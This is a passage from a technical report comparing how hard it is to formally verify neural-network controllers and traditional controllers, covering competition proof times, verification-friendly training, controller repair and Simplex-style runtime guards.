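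The linear proof takes unusually little work, but small changes to the system can invalidate it. If the actuator in the first example can only deliver commands between −1 and 1, a plant starting at x = 6 moves to 1.2 × 6 − 1 = 6.2, then to 6.44, and never returns to the target. The controller is still stable near the target, but the proof no longer covers every starting state.

Actuator limits also produce the same kind of bends as ReLU neurons. If a linear law asks for an acceleration z and the car can deliver only −3 to 2 m/s², the actual acceleration is

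−3 + ReLU(z + 3) − ReLU(z − 2).

Model predictive control has many such bends. In the common version with a linear model, linear limits and a quadratic cost, each planned acceleration is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or between them. For each combination, the best plan is a linear formula in the measured state. A plan with ten accelerations has up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and limits on distance add more. As with a neural network, many of them never occur. With a nonlinear model, the optimiser may also return a plan that is only locally optimal, so a proof has to cover the plan it returns rather than the ideal one.

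In gain scheduling, every setting can be stable while the schedule is not. In the car-following example, the gains 0.1 and 0.2 for the gap and the relative speed give a stable loop, and so do the gains 1 and 2.4. But if the controller alternates between them every second, deviations grow by about 47% every two seconds. A single matrix P that satisfies the Lyapunov inequality for every setting would rule this out. Searching for one takes fairly little computation, often about as much time as solving a separate Lyapunov equation for each setting, according to Boyd and Balakrishnan in *Control System Analysis and Synthesis via Linear Matrix Inequalities*. But a safe schedule may have no such matrix, for instance if it is safe only because it switches slowly, and the engineer then needs a more complicated proof.

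Large lookup tables have a similar problem. A table with four inputs and 20 values per input has 160,000 entries, and a controller that interpolates between them follows a different formula in each cell. A proof may have to examine every cell that the system can reach, so a small neural network could well be easier to verify.

Nonlinear plants are hard to verify with any controller. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, describe the extra computation needed for each added dimension as a general problem of reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system can enter. Some traditional methods cover the state space with a grid. With ten points per variable, the grid for a drone model with 12 variables has a trillion points. A neural network adds to this difficulty because the verification tool must handle the nonlinearity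 of both the network and the plant.

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows that, with no time limit, no algorithm can decide for every ReLU controller whether the loop will ever reach a given set of states. The proof uses a minimal computer with two counters, whose instructions add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another instruction if a counter is zero. A network with three inputs and three outputs carries out one instruction per control step, and the plant just passes the output back as the next state. The loop reaches the "stop" state exactly when the program stops, and no algorithm can decide whether that happens for all programs.

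The same limit applies without neural networks. Schilling and Zimmermann cite earlier proofs that the problem is undecidable for sufficiently complex plants with no controller, and for linear hybrid automata, which combine simple continuous motion with switches between modes. It is also undecidable for decision-tree controllers, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no comparisons. These results concern unlimited time, and particular systems can still be proved safe. For a ReLU controller and a linear plant over a fixed number of steps, the whole run is one large ReLU network, so the problem is decidable, though it may take exponential time.

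Traditional design has a practical advantage that these worst-case results don't reflect. Engineers often choose a structure for which a proof already exists, as with LQR, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning optimises a reward and leaves the proof for later. Some researchers therefore train a controller and its certificate together. A learned controller can also keep the simple structure. If training adjusts only the gains K in u = −Kx, the Lyapunov calculation takes no longer than it would for gains an engineer chose.

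## How long do safety proofs take for each kind of controller?

The yearly ARCH competition provides measured proof times for particular systems. In 2026 it had one category for neural network controllers and others for linear and nonlinear systems without learned components. Many proofs in all three took between a second and a few minutes. However, no plant appeared with both kinds of controller, so the results don't give a simple ratio between the times needed to verify learned and traditional controllers.

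### Neural network controllers

In the neural network category, Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on 12 problems, using one 64-core server. The table shows how many seconds three of the tools took to complete a proof for seven of the problems. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. "Unsolved" means the tool returned no verdict, and a dash means it has no result.

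| System | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Simple car | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 3 s | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s | unsolved | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 5 s | 33.4 | 3,466 | unsolved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unsolved | – | unsolved |
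| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 227 (reduced starting set) | unsolved | – |

The fourth tool, immrax, took only 0.12 s for cruise control. But it assumed the network updates its command continuously rather than every 0.1 s, so it solved a slightly different problem.

The best tool varies from one system to another. For the quadrotor, CORA needed 33 s, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach completed a proof only after its developers narrowed the range of each of six variables by a factor of 100, leaving a trillionth of the original volume. For the double pendulum, CORA was the tool that failed. A long proof time may therefore reflect a poor match between the tool and the problem rather than a difficult controller.

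CORA ran for 95 s on spacecraft docking without reaching an answer. Simulated runs looked stable, but the set that CORA computed grew rapidly over time. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, which is nonlinear:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance,

with speed in m/s and distance in metres. The requirement also leaves very little margin. The closest starting point is 99 m from the target, so the limit there is 0.403 m/s, and the fastest allowed starting speed is 0.396 m/s. A tool can therefore overestimate the speed by less than 2% before the proof fails. JuliaReach did complete a proof, in about 7 s, when its developers halved the range of starting velocities. This reduces the highest starting speed to 0.198 m/s, about half the limit.

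The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 s, so a proof of safety over 10 s of operation has to cover 500 evaluations of the network. CORA completed the proof in 227 s, but only with each of the four starting ranges cut to 40% of its original width, which left about 2.6% of the original starting set.

These are all small problems. The networks have fewer than 1,000 neurons and at most five hidden layers, and the longest proof covers 40 s. A proof time also means little without the size of the starting set it covers, and many of these sets are tiny. The simple car starts in a square 0.05 units wide, with a heading range of 0.01 radians (0.6°) and a speed range of 0.01. Covering a square one unit wide, every heading and a speed range of one unit with boxes of this size would take about 25 million proofs, or more than six years of computing at 8 s each. Larger boxes might work, so the true figure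 could be much lower.

### Systems without learned components

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Linear Continuous Dynamics* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) reports times for CORA and JuliaReach on eight linear problems. The largest system that CORA handled was a model of heat spreading through a block, with 125,000 state variables, which took 20 minutes. A coarser version with 1,000 variables took 3 s. The heat model has no controller, but the same methods apply to a linear plant with a linear controller, because the two together are also a linear system. The largest plant in the neural network category has 12 state variables. This difference in scale is the clearest advantage for traditional control in the competition results.

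The linear problems also include controlled systems, such as an electromechanical car brake with a PI controller (PID without the derivative term). The controller acts 1,001 times in 0.1 s. CORA proved in 22.7 s that the brake does not overshoot its target position, and JuliaReach proved it in 0.1 s. The brake always starts from the same state, which makes the problem easier than one with a range of starting states.

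Another problem involves a platoon of three vehicles that may lose radio contact at any time. CORA took 7.8 s to prove one spacing limit over 20 s of driving and 25 s to prove a stricter one. JuliaReach took 22 s for the looser limit and 180 s for the stricter one. A small margin can thus make proofs take longer for traditional systems too. When contact could be lost only within certain time windows, CORA proved the looser limit for unlimited time in 162 s.

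Nonlinear systems take longer. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Nonlinear Dynamics* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) includes a car that follows a planned path through traffic under linear feedback. JuliaReach verified it in 32 s, CORA in 152 s, and a third tool, DynIbex, in 573 s. The report also includes a chemical reaction with three substances and no controller. CORA took 151 to 310 s for it, depending on the reaction rates, longer than it took for the learned quadrotor controller.

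The reaction illustrates how much the method of proof matters. One task was to bound the sum of the three concentrations *x*, *y* and *z*, which should always be 1. Their rates of change are

−αx + βyz, αx − βyz − γy² and γy²,

where α, β and γ are constants. The rates add up to zero, so the sum never changes. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that works with formulas rather than numerical sets, proved this in 0.2 s for all three versions of the reaction. DynIbex took between 14 minutes and 1.8 hours per version to compute a close approximation. Engineers who design a traditional controller around a simple formula may gain a similar shortcut, and times for reachable-set tools alone would not show it.

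### The closest matches

The spacecraft problems allow a nearly direct comparison. The docking network and the traditional rendezvous controller both steer one spacecraft towards another, and both models use the same linear equations for relative motion. CORA took 52 s to verify the traditional controller over 300 minutes of flight, but couldn't verify the network over 40 s of flight.

Part of this difference comes from the tasks. The traditional spacecraft starts at rest within a 50 m square, whereas the learned one starts with a range of velocities, some very close to the speed limit. The type of controller probably matters too. The traditional system is linear within each mode, so CORA has to handle only a few mode changes, while the docking proof has to pass through a nonlinear network 40 times.

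Mode changes can also make proofs take longer. When the traditional spacecraft aborts its approach at exactly 120 minutes, CORA takes 11 s. When the abort can happen at any time in the first 240 minutes, CORA takes 239 s, and JuliaReach has no result.

In the two car problems, however, the proof was faster for the learned controller. CORA took 8 s for the simple car, which is controlled by a network of 500 neurons, and 152 s for the path-following car, which has a traditional controller. The equations of motion are similar, but the path-following car is subject to sensor errors, and its unknown disturbance in acceleration can be 3,000 times as large. Its model also has ten variables instead of four, and five of them come from the planned path. These differences could easily account for the longer time.

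Proof times can also differ greatly between controllers of the same kind on one plant. CORA took 412 s for one navigation network and 2.3 s for another that steers the same robot. A fair comparison between kinds would therefore need several controllers of each. The rotating rigid body would suit such a comparison because its network learned to imitate a known nonlinear controller. Researchers could run CORA on both controllers with the same starting set, but the competition includes only the network. An earlier edition included another plant from the table, a quadrotor, with a conventional controller, according to *ARCH COMP19 Category Report Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Nonlinear Dynamics*. The teams that year used different computers and older software, so their times are hard to compare with those of 2026.

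### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, looks like a natural test case. Its standard form looks up advice in large numerical tables, and researchers have trained neural networks to replace the tables and save memory. The network version in the competition, VerticalCAS, gives the pilot one of nine instructions each second, such as "do not descend". It consists of nine small networks, one for each possible previous instruction. Their inputs are the relative altitude of the two aircraft, the climb rate of the pilot's aircraft and the time until the two meet horizontally.

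In the test, the aircraft is 129 to 133 ft above an intruder and descending. It must stay more than 100 ft away vertically at each of the next ten seconds. Pilots may respond with different accelerations, so the tools used either a middle value or the worst one. CORA and CROWN-Reach reached the same verdicts.

| Starting descent rate | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | safe | safe |
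| 22.5 ft/s | safe | violation |
| 25.5 ft/s | violation | violation |
| 28.5 ft/s | violation | violation |

Each verdict took less than 0.4 s. JuliaReach, which tried only the middle response, agreed and needed at most 0.02 s.

No controller, including a lookup table, could have avoided the violations at the two highest descent rates, so they are not evidence about the quality of the networks. The strongest upward acceleration in the model is a third of gravity, or 10.7 ft/s². An aircraft that starts 129 ft above the intruder and descends at 25.5 ft/s loses 20.1 ft in the first second, even if it pulls up that hard immediately. It loses another 9.4 ft in the next second, which leaves 99.5 ft. The violation at 22.5 ft/s was avoidable, because pulling up at a third of gravity from the start would have kept the aircraft at least 105 ft away.

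None of these violations is a near-collision. The aircraft start 25 s apart horizontally, so when the one descending at 25.5 ft/s breaks the vertical limit, they are still 23 s from meeting.

The competition did not include the tables, so it gives no proof times for them. A tool could analyse a table by finding every cell that the current set of states overlaps and following each instruction in those cells. With only three inputs and an initial altitude range of 4 ft, this would probably be quick too. But a proof for the table would not apply to the network, because the network only approximates the table and may choose a different instruction near the boundary between two instructions.

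### Faster methods and their limits

Two 2026 papers report large speed-ups in verifying neural network controllers, though not on every problem. In the first, Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER, the branch-and-bound tool described earlier, on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, with motion calculated in discrete time steps. CLIPPER proved six of the eight requirements that hold, and computed reachable sets for the other four problems.

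CLIPPER's largest gains in speed were over two older tools that turn the whole problem into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the simple car, these tools took 3,941 s and 16,348 s, and CLIPPER took 79 s. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the car, at 13 s, but took 60 s on cruise control, where CLIPPER took 0.5 s. None of the six tools in the comparison solved the quadrotor or the docking problem.

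In the other paper, Akinwande and colleagues present FABRIC, which works from both ends of a run. They compute the states the system can reach from its starting set, as usual, but stop before the end of the run. They then work backwards from the goal to find states that are certain to reach it, and check that the forward set lies inside that region. For safety, they work backwards from the unsafe states and check that the resulting set doesn't overlap the forward set. In the simple car problem, they compute 47 steps forwards and 3 backwards.

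The table compares FABRIC with a forward-only method. The ranges cover networks with half, the same and twice as many neurons as those in the competition. The FABRIC times are totals for the two backward analyses, one for reaching the goal and one for safety, because a single forward run checks both requirements.

| System | Forward only | FABRIC |
|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 2–3 s | 17–26 s |
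| Simple car | 1,158–2,928 s | 521–793 s |
| Rotating rigid body | 5,823–7,223 s | 10,808–14,841 s |

FABRIC was about two to four times as fast for the car but slower for the other two systems. For a single requirement, it was up to 7.6 times as fast for the car.

Network size had a fairly small effect on proof time in these tests. With the forward-only method, doubling the number of neurons used in the competition made the proof take 2.5 times as long for the car and 1.2 times as long for the rigid body. Halving the number made both proofs slightly slower. For networks of this size, much of the proof time may therefore be spent computing the plant's motion, which a proof for a traditional controller would also require.

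### What run-time leaves out

These times exclude the work of writing the plant's equations. Simplifying the equations can make a proof faster but less relevant. In the competition, the cruise control network receives exact distances and speeds, with no radar noise, and the quadrotor always starts level and without rotation. More realistic models can take longer to verify. On the brake problem, JuliaReach's time rose from 0.1 s to 0.17 s when the model allowed small errors in the controller's timing. It rose to 17 s when the physical parameters could vary as well, even though that proof covered a shorter period.

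How a model treats time can change whether a controller passes. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that a single-pendulum network meets its requirement when it updates its command every 0.05 s. immrax found that the same network misses a deadline when it updates continuously. The requirement also fails when the pendulum's motion is calculated in discrete steps, as in the CLIPPER tests. Real controllers update at intervals, but they also have delays that none of these models includes.

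Published times usually come from people who know the tools very well. The CORA team tuned its settings for every neural network problem. For VerticalCAS, the CORA and JuliaReach teams each wrote a custom algorithm. JuliaReach's fastest proof took 0.001 s, but the competition didn't time the programming work behind it.

Althoff and colleagues point out that most users have neither the time nor the knowledge to tune these tools. They therefore included six randomly generated linear problems that the developers could not see in advance. JuliaReach had been faster than CORA on many of the familiar problems, but it completed only the two smallest random ones and crashed on the third. CORA, which can choose its settings automatically, solved all six in under a minute each, including one with 5,000 variables. The neural network category has no such test, so its times are a poor guide to how long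 an ordinary engineer would need.

The reported times also mostly leave out failed attempts. The 227 s for the cart-pole covers only the reduced starting set, not any earlier attempts with larger ones. JuliaReach's entry for the quadrotor gives the verdict as unknown and the time as 9.5 s, but 9.5 s is how long it took to prove the much smaller version. Bugs in the tools take up time too. KeYmaera X has no result for the path-following car because its developer introduced a bug while moving the tool to a new version of its programming language.

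The times also go out of date quickly. On the same hardware, JuliaReach's proof for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes in 2025 to 14 minutes in 2026, after its developers rewrote some of its libraries. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, reported speed-ups of up to ten times in a single year. A comparison between learned and traditional controllers would have to use tools from the same year, because differences in proof time could otherwise come from software improvements.

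## Can a controller be trained so that it is cheap to verify?

Sasaki and colleagues report on a competition in which CORA verified two navigation networks of the same size that steer the same simulated robot. CORA took several minutes to verify the network with standard training and about two seconds to verify the one trained on sets of states instead of single states. Training can therefore affect verification time much more than doubling the number of neurons did in the FABRIC tests.

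The robot starts at rest in a square 0.2 units wide. It must avoid an obstacle for 6 s and then be inside a goal square. Each network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and sets the robot's turning rate and acceleration every 0.2 s.

| Tool | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s | 22.5 s |
| JuliaReach | unsolved | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | 32.6 s |

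Both networks meet the requirement, so the slower proofs do not mean that the controller is unsafe. The speed-up is 181-fold for CORA but only sixfold for CROWN-Reach, which cut the starting square into 640 boxes for one network and 25 for the other. CORA may gain most because the training method uses CORA's set calculations, and three of the method's four inventors also develop CORA. JuliaReach's results suggest that the benefit extends to other tools, but the comparison covers only one network of each kind, which is a very small sample.

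### Training on sets of states

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) builds its method on DDPG, the algorithm from the MathWorks cruise control example. The method gives the actor network a small box of states around the current one, rather than a single state, and computes a zonotope that contains every action the network could choose for states in that box. The agent carries out the action at the centre of this set, and the usual DDPG update improves that action. An extra term in the update shrinks the set by reducing the logarithm of its width.

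The computed set can be wide because the network is sensitive to small changes or because the computation is imprecise. The extra term reduces both the sensitivity and the imprecision. Suppose a network contains two identical neurons, ReLU(x), and adds one to its output with weight 5 and the other with weight −5. They cancel exactly, so they never change a command, and ordinary training does not penalise them. But if x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, a tool that bounds each neuron separately can only show that their weighted sum lies between −0.25 and 0.25. With weights of 1 and −1, the range would be ±0.05. Set-based training penalises the wide range and so pushes the weights down.

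Small improvements compound over the 30 steps of the navigation proof. If the computed set grew by 10% at each step, it would end up 17 times as wide as it began, compared with about 4 times as wide if it grew by 5%.

Wendl and colleagues also tested adversarial training, in which the algorithm disturbs each measurement in the most harmful way it can find. These networks withstood the type of attack they had trained on, but their provable worst-case reward was no better than with standard training. Tools could verify the set-trained networks for measurement errors up to nine times as large. A network that survives many attacks therefore isn't necessarily easy to verify.

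The main drawback is that the trained controller can be more cautious. In a test where a drone had to reach a target height, the most robust network moved it more slowly, so it arrived later. When measurement errors are small or absent, a standard network can earn more reward. Training took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as with standard DDPG, or 4 to 5 times as long in a variant that also shrinks the critic's output. The method doesn't guarantee that a proof will succeed, so engineers still have to run a verification tool afterwards.

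### Training a controller together with its certificate

Another approach is to train two networks at once: a controller and its Lyapunov function V, which must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, also require that for every state in a chosen box with V below a threshold ρ,

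V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) × V(state),

and that the next state is still in the box. With κ = 0.1, V falls by at least 10% per step, so it drops below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps. The states with V < ρ form the certified region, from which the system is certain to return to its target.

For safety without convergence, a barrier function h can take the place of V. It is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge. In a tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues give the condition as

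rate of change of h ≥ −αh.

With α = 0.5 per second, h may fall by at most 2 per second when it is 4, and by at most 0.5 per second when it is 1. At the edge of the region, h is 0 and must not fall, so the system can't leave.

Both conditions concern what happens next from each state, so the proof avoids the errors that build up in a reachable set over many steps, and it covers unlimited time. However, the tool has to check a whole region of the state space, which is often much larger than the starting sets in the competition.

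The pair is usually trained in a loop. A learner adjusts both networks until they meet the conditions at a sample of states. A search then looks for states that break a condition and adds any it finds to the sample, and training resumes. When the search finds no more, a formal tool checks the entire region. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls it surprising that an imprecise learner and a formal verifier work well together on so many problems.

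However, the loop often needs a good starting point, such as an LQR controller, and removing violations one at a time doesn't make the network easy to bound. Shi and colleagues therefore train on boxes of states. For each box, they compute a guaranteed upper bound on how badly any state in it could violate the conditions, and adjust both networks to reduce that bound. They split boxes that remain unproved. For a drone that moves in a vertical plane, the number of boxes grew from about 46,000 to 29 million.

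The table compares this method with Yang and colleagues' earlier work using counterexamples. The last column gives the certified region as a share of the box that Shi and colleagues tried to cover.

| System | State variables | Proof time, counterexamples | Proof time, boxes | Increase in region | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 times | 88% |
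| Path following, wide steering limit | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 1.1 times | 58% |
| Planar drone | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 17 times | 1.0% |
| Planar drone, incomplete measurements | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 164 times | 0.1% |

These proof times exclude training, which took 1.5 hours for the six-variable drone and had already split the boxes that the verifier starts from. Without those pre-split boxes, the proof took 144 s instead of 49 s. For the eight-variable drone, it did not finish in 12 hours. Much of the computation has therefore moved from verification to training, although for the largest system the total was still lower than with counterexamples. The tutorial by Li and colleagues cites only a fivefold speed-up for a planar drone, so the 80-fold figure in the table may not be typical.

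The certified share of the box also falls quickly as state variables are added. A proof that covers 1% of the box may be enough if the drone always starts near its hovering position, but not if a gust can carry it outside the certified region.

Proving stability over a larger region can take much longer. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, first train the controller and V to cover as large a region as possible, expanding the training box as they go, and then remove counterexamples. For a pole balanced on a cart, their certified region has a volume of about 306, compared with 1.35 for Shi and colleagues, but the proof took 21 hours instead of 2.7 seconds. Part of the extra time is because their proof covers continuous motion, which is harder to bound than motion in discrete steps.

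In the same experiments, controllers could perform well in simulation and still fail verification. After the first stage of training, every sampled run of the cart-pole ended at the target, yet none of the controllers passed the formal check. All of them passed after the second stage. For the planar drone, which has six state variables, the team could prove only that it never leaves a certain region, and the proof took 58 hours. For a full drone with 12 variables, they simulated over a million runs, all of which converged. By the 3/*n* rule, that supports a failure rate below about three in a million for the starting states they sampled. But searches still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition, so the certificate was invalid.

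Other designs also reduce the work of verification. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses a network structure in which V is always positive away from the target, so the verifier has one fewer condition to check. It also enlarges the certified region after training without changing the networks. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) mentions, in its review of earlier methods, a step that replaces the trained certificate with a smaller network before the proof. This can make verification easier without affecting how the controller behaves, because the certificate is not part of the running system.

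Random disturbances make the problem harder. For systems with continuous random noise, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports valid certificates where an earlier method found none, but its bound-based training extends only to systems with five state variables. Guarantees can also be more conservative than necessary. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a network uses a magnet to hold an iron ball in mid-air, and the ball appears to return to its position from a larger region than the proof covers.

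### Replacing the network with a simpler form

An engineer can also train a large network and then fit something simpler to its behaviour, such as a decision tree, a short program or a formula. This is called distillation. A verification tool can treat each branch of a decision tree separately, without approximating any neurons.

Suppose a tree replaces the linear law u = −0.7x for the earlier one-variable plant, x⁺ = 1.2x + u. The tree has three rules: apply −0.6 if x is above 0.5, apply 0.6 if x is below −0.5, and otherwise do nothing. If x starts between 0.5 and 1, the next state lies between 0 and 0.6. If x starts between −0.5 and 0.5, the next state lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The negative side is symmetrical. Any start between −1 and 1 therefore leads to a state within ±0.6, and the system stays in that range. This proof takes only a few multiplications, but the controller no longer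 brings x to zero. A deviation of 0.1 grows by 20% per step until it passes 0.5, when the tree pushes it back.

A tree with more branches would reduce this error but give the verification tool more cases to check. If engineers verify the tree but install the original network in the car, the proof doesn't apply unless they also bound the difference between the two. Synthify, the falsification tool that fits linear programs to a network, avoids this problem by testing any violations it finds in those programs on the original network.

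Engineers can also train a controller in a simple form from the start. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use controllers that divide the state space into many small cells and apply a single action throughout each one. Gradient-based training still works, and it produces an exact logic circuit. In one cruise control experiment, repeatedly verifying and retraining a controller until a proof succeeded took an average of 25 s for cell-based controllers and 1,760 s for ReLU networks. The experiment used different verification tools for the two types, so the type of controller may explain only part of the difference. Kresse and colleagues report that such circuits performed about as well as ordinary networks in earlier tests, even on a simulated humanoid robot. However, a proof may still have to cover a huge number of cells.

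### Imitating model predictive control

A network that imitates an MPC controller can avoid the delay of solving an optimisation problem at every step. It can also keep some of the MPC controller's guarantees if engineers can bound the difference between the two controllers' commands and the original design can tolerate a disturbance of that size.

Suppose the linear law u = −0.7x stands in for MPC, and a network's command never differs from it by more than 0.05. The loop becomes

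x⁺ = 0.5x + error.

Half of any earlier deviation remains at each step, and the network adds at most 0.05, so the total effect of its errors cannot exceed 0.05/(1 − 0.5) = 0.1. If x must stay within ±1, the engineer can design the original controller to keep it within ±0.9, which leaves a margin of 0.1 but reduces the operating range. If the network's error could reach 0.5, the margin would use up the whole range and the method would fail.

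The error bound can be hard to establish because a formal tool has to compare the two controllers over the entire region, and the MPC law may consist of thousands of linear pieces. Sampling is easier but gives a weaker result. By the 3/*n* rule, if 3,000 random states show no error above 0.05, up to about 0.1% of states could still exceed it, and a car may spend much of its time in those states.

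It may be quicker to verify the network directly, without referring to the controller it imitated. In the competition, three tools verified the simple-car network within seconds, and that network had learned from an MPC controller. But the car reached its target only at the last moment, so the tools needed high precision. Imitation therefore doesn't guarantee a comfortable margin.

A network that copies MPC also loses the advantage RL had in drone racing, where RL could use an objective that MPC could not optimise.

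### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When a proof fails, engineers can retrain the network, but this may introduce faults elsewhere. Kresse and colleagues developed a more targeted method, ReachECO, for their cell-based controllers. It uses the failed proof to determine which actions to change.

The action just before a violation is often not the one that caused it. In the earlier example, a car closing on another at 12 m/s needed a gap of at least 24 m. If the gap is only 20 m, no action can prevent the violation, and the mistake was failing to brake earlier.

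ReachECO computes the reachable states forwards until it finds a set from which the controller's next action could be unsafe. It then tries other actions. If none works, it goes back one step and looks for a sequence of actions that stays safe for one step longer, going back further if necessary. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so an optimisation program looks for one action per cell that works for all of them. ReachECO installs the changes as a small patch and resumes the proof from the earliest step they affect. It ends with either a verified controller or the result "unknown".

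In cruise control, the requirement was to avoid a collision with a car driving at constant speed. ReachECO repaired all five test controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time, from starting sets that covered about 96% of the relevant states from which a collision is avoidable. The time depended on how much it knew in advance:

| Information given to ReachECO | Time for repair and proof | Actions changed |
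|---|---|---|
| All states from which a collision is unavoidable | 2 s | 8% |
| Only the collision states, with full braking as the only repair | 19 s | 13% |

Even with the fuller information, retraining the same type of controller until it passed the proof took 25 s and changed 97% of its actions. Another retraining method, which was given only the collision states, produced no controller that was safe in every simulation. ReachECO's repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, so in this case making the controller safe did not reduce its performance.

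In another test, a controller for a simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 runs, but the proof of its safety failed after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells and completed the proof in 42 s. The original proof may have failed because of a rare fault that the simulations missed, or because the bounds were imprecise. If the bounds were the cause, the patch made the controller easier to prove safe without making it safer.

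ReachECO also repaired and verified three controllers for a version of the spacecraft docking task. For the one with the most unsafe behaviour, it changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. None of the three was the standard network that the competition's tools failed to verify, so verifying that network remains an open problem.

The method currently works only for cell-based controllers on systems with few state variables. Looking many steps ahead also requires much more computation. When the cars could start up to 100 m apart, some repairs required planning at least 11 steps ahead. With 11 possible actions per step, that gives about 285 billion sequences, so the team allowed only full braking when ReachECO was not given the unavoidable collisions in advance.

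### Using AI to design a conventional controller

AI can also help to design a conventional control law or find its certificate, and then play no part in operation. Verification is no harder in this case, because a proof doesn't depend on where the formula came from. Suppose an AI system proposes the law u = −0.7x − 0.1x³ for the one-variable plant. The next state is then

x⁺ = x × (0.5 − 0.1x²),

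and the deviation shrinks whenever the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. This is true for x² < 15, so the controller is stable for any start within about ±3.9. An engineer can check this in a minute without knowing anything about the AI system. The check also reveals a drawback. The cubic term makes the controller respond more strongly to moderate deviations, but the plain linear law was stable from every starting state.

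Alfarano and colleagues gave an early example of AI finding certificates in their 2023 paper *Discovering Lyapunov Functions with Transformers*, which Shi and colleagues cite. Transformers are the type of network behind modern language models. AI can also help build the proof method. Kresse and colleagues used generative AI to derive the first versions of the formulas that bound their systems' motion between control steps, and to help write their proofs. They reviewed this work themselves, which matters because an error in such a formula could invalidate every later safety proof.

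A fixed, simple structure can limit a controller's performance however well an algorithm tunes it. Shi and colleagues report that jointly trained networks outperform LQR on the systems they studied. In the ball-catching test, the tuned geometric controller also performed much worse than the neural network when time was short. With more time, the two performed almost equally well, and the simpler geometric controller would be easier to verify.

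## Can a simple verified controller guard a learned one?

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and add a guard, an approach called runtime assurance. The guard monitors the running system and overrides the network's commands when they could lead to danger. If engineers can prove that the guard keeps the system safe whatever the network does, the safety proof doesn't have to cover the network.

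### The Simplex architecture

The classic design is the Simplex architecture. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) divide it into an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes.

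At each control step, the learned controller proposes a command. The monitor works out whether the backup could still keep the system safe if the learned controller stayed in charge until the next check. If so, the switch sends the learned command to the actuators. Otherwise it sends the backup's command. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't have to do the same job as the learned controller. In cruise control, the backup may only need to brake.

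In traditional Simplex, once the backup takes over, it stays in control for good, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The design proposed in that paper can return control to the neural network. To prevent rapid switching back and forth, engineers can require a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking it away.

Nesti and colleagues built such a guard for a real pendulum and a small rover. Neural networks usually run on an operating system like Linux, where commands may arrive late. The researchers therefore put the network and the guard on isolated parts of the same chip, so that a late command or a cyber-attack on the network's side would not disable the backup. For the pendulum, the monitor relies on the backup's region of attraction, the set of states from which the backup is certain to bring the system back.

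The monitor has to switch well before the edge of that region. In the earlier plant, x⁺ = 1.2x + u with commands limited to ±1, a backup can stop x from growing only if x is at most 5, because 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5. One bad command can turn x into 1.2x + 1, which is more than 5 if x is above about 3.3, so the monitor has to take over by then.

### A switching rule from stopping distances

For cruise control, a switching rule follows from stopping distances. Suppose both cars can brake at up to 3 m/s², and the learned controller can request any acceleration from −3 to 2 m/s². The backup controller brakes at 3 m/s² until the car stops. The guard must prevent a collision even if the lead car brakes to a standstill.

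A car travelling at v m/s needs v²/(2 × 3) = v²/6 metres to stop. If the lead car's speed is w, the space left between the cars after both have stopped is

margin = gap + w²/6 − v²/6.

With a gap of 100 m, a following speed of 30 m/s and a lead speed of 20 m/s, the margin is 100 + 67 − 150 = 17 m.

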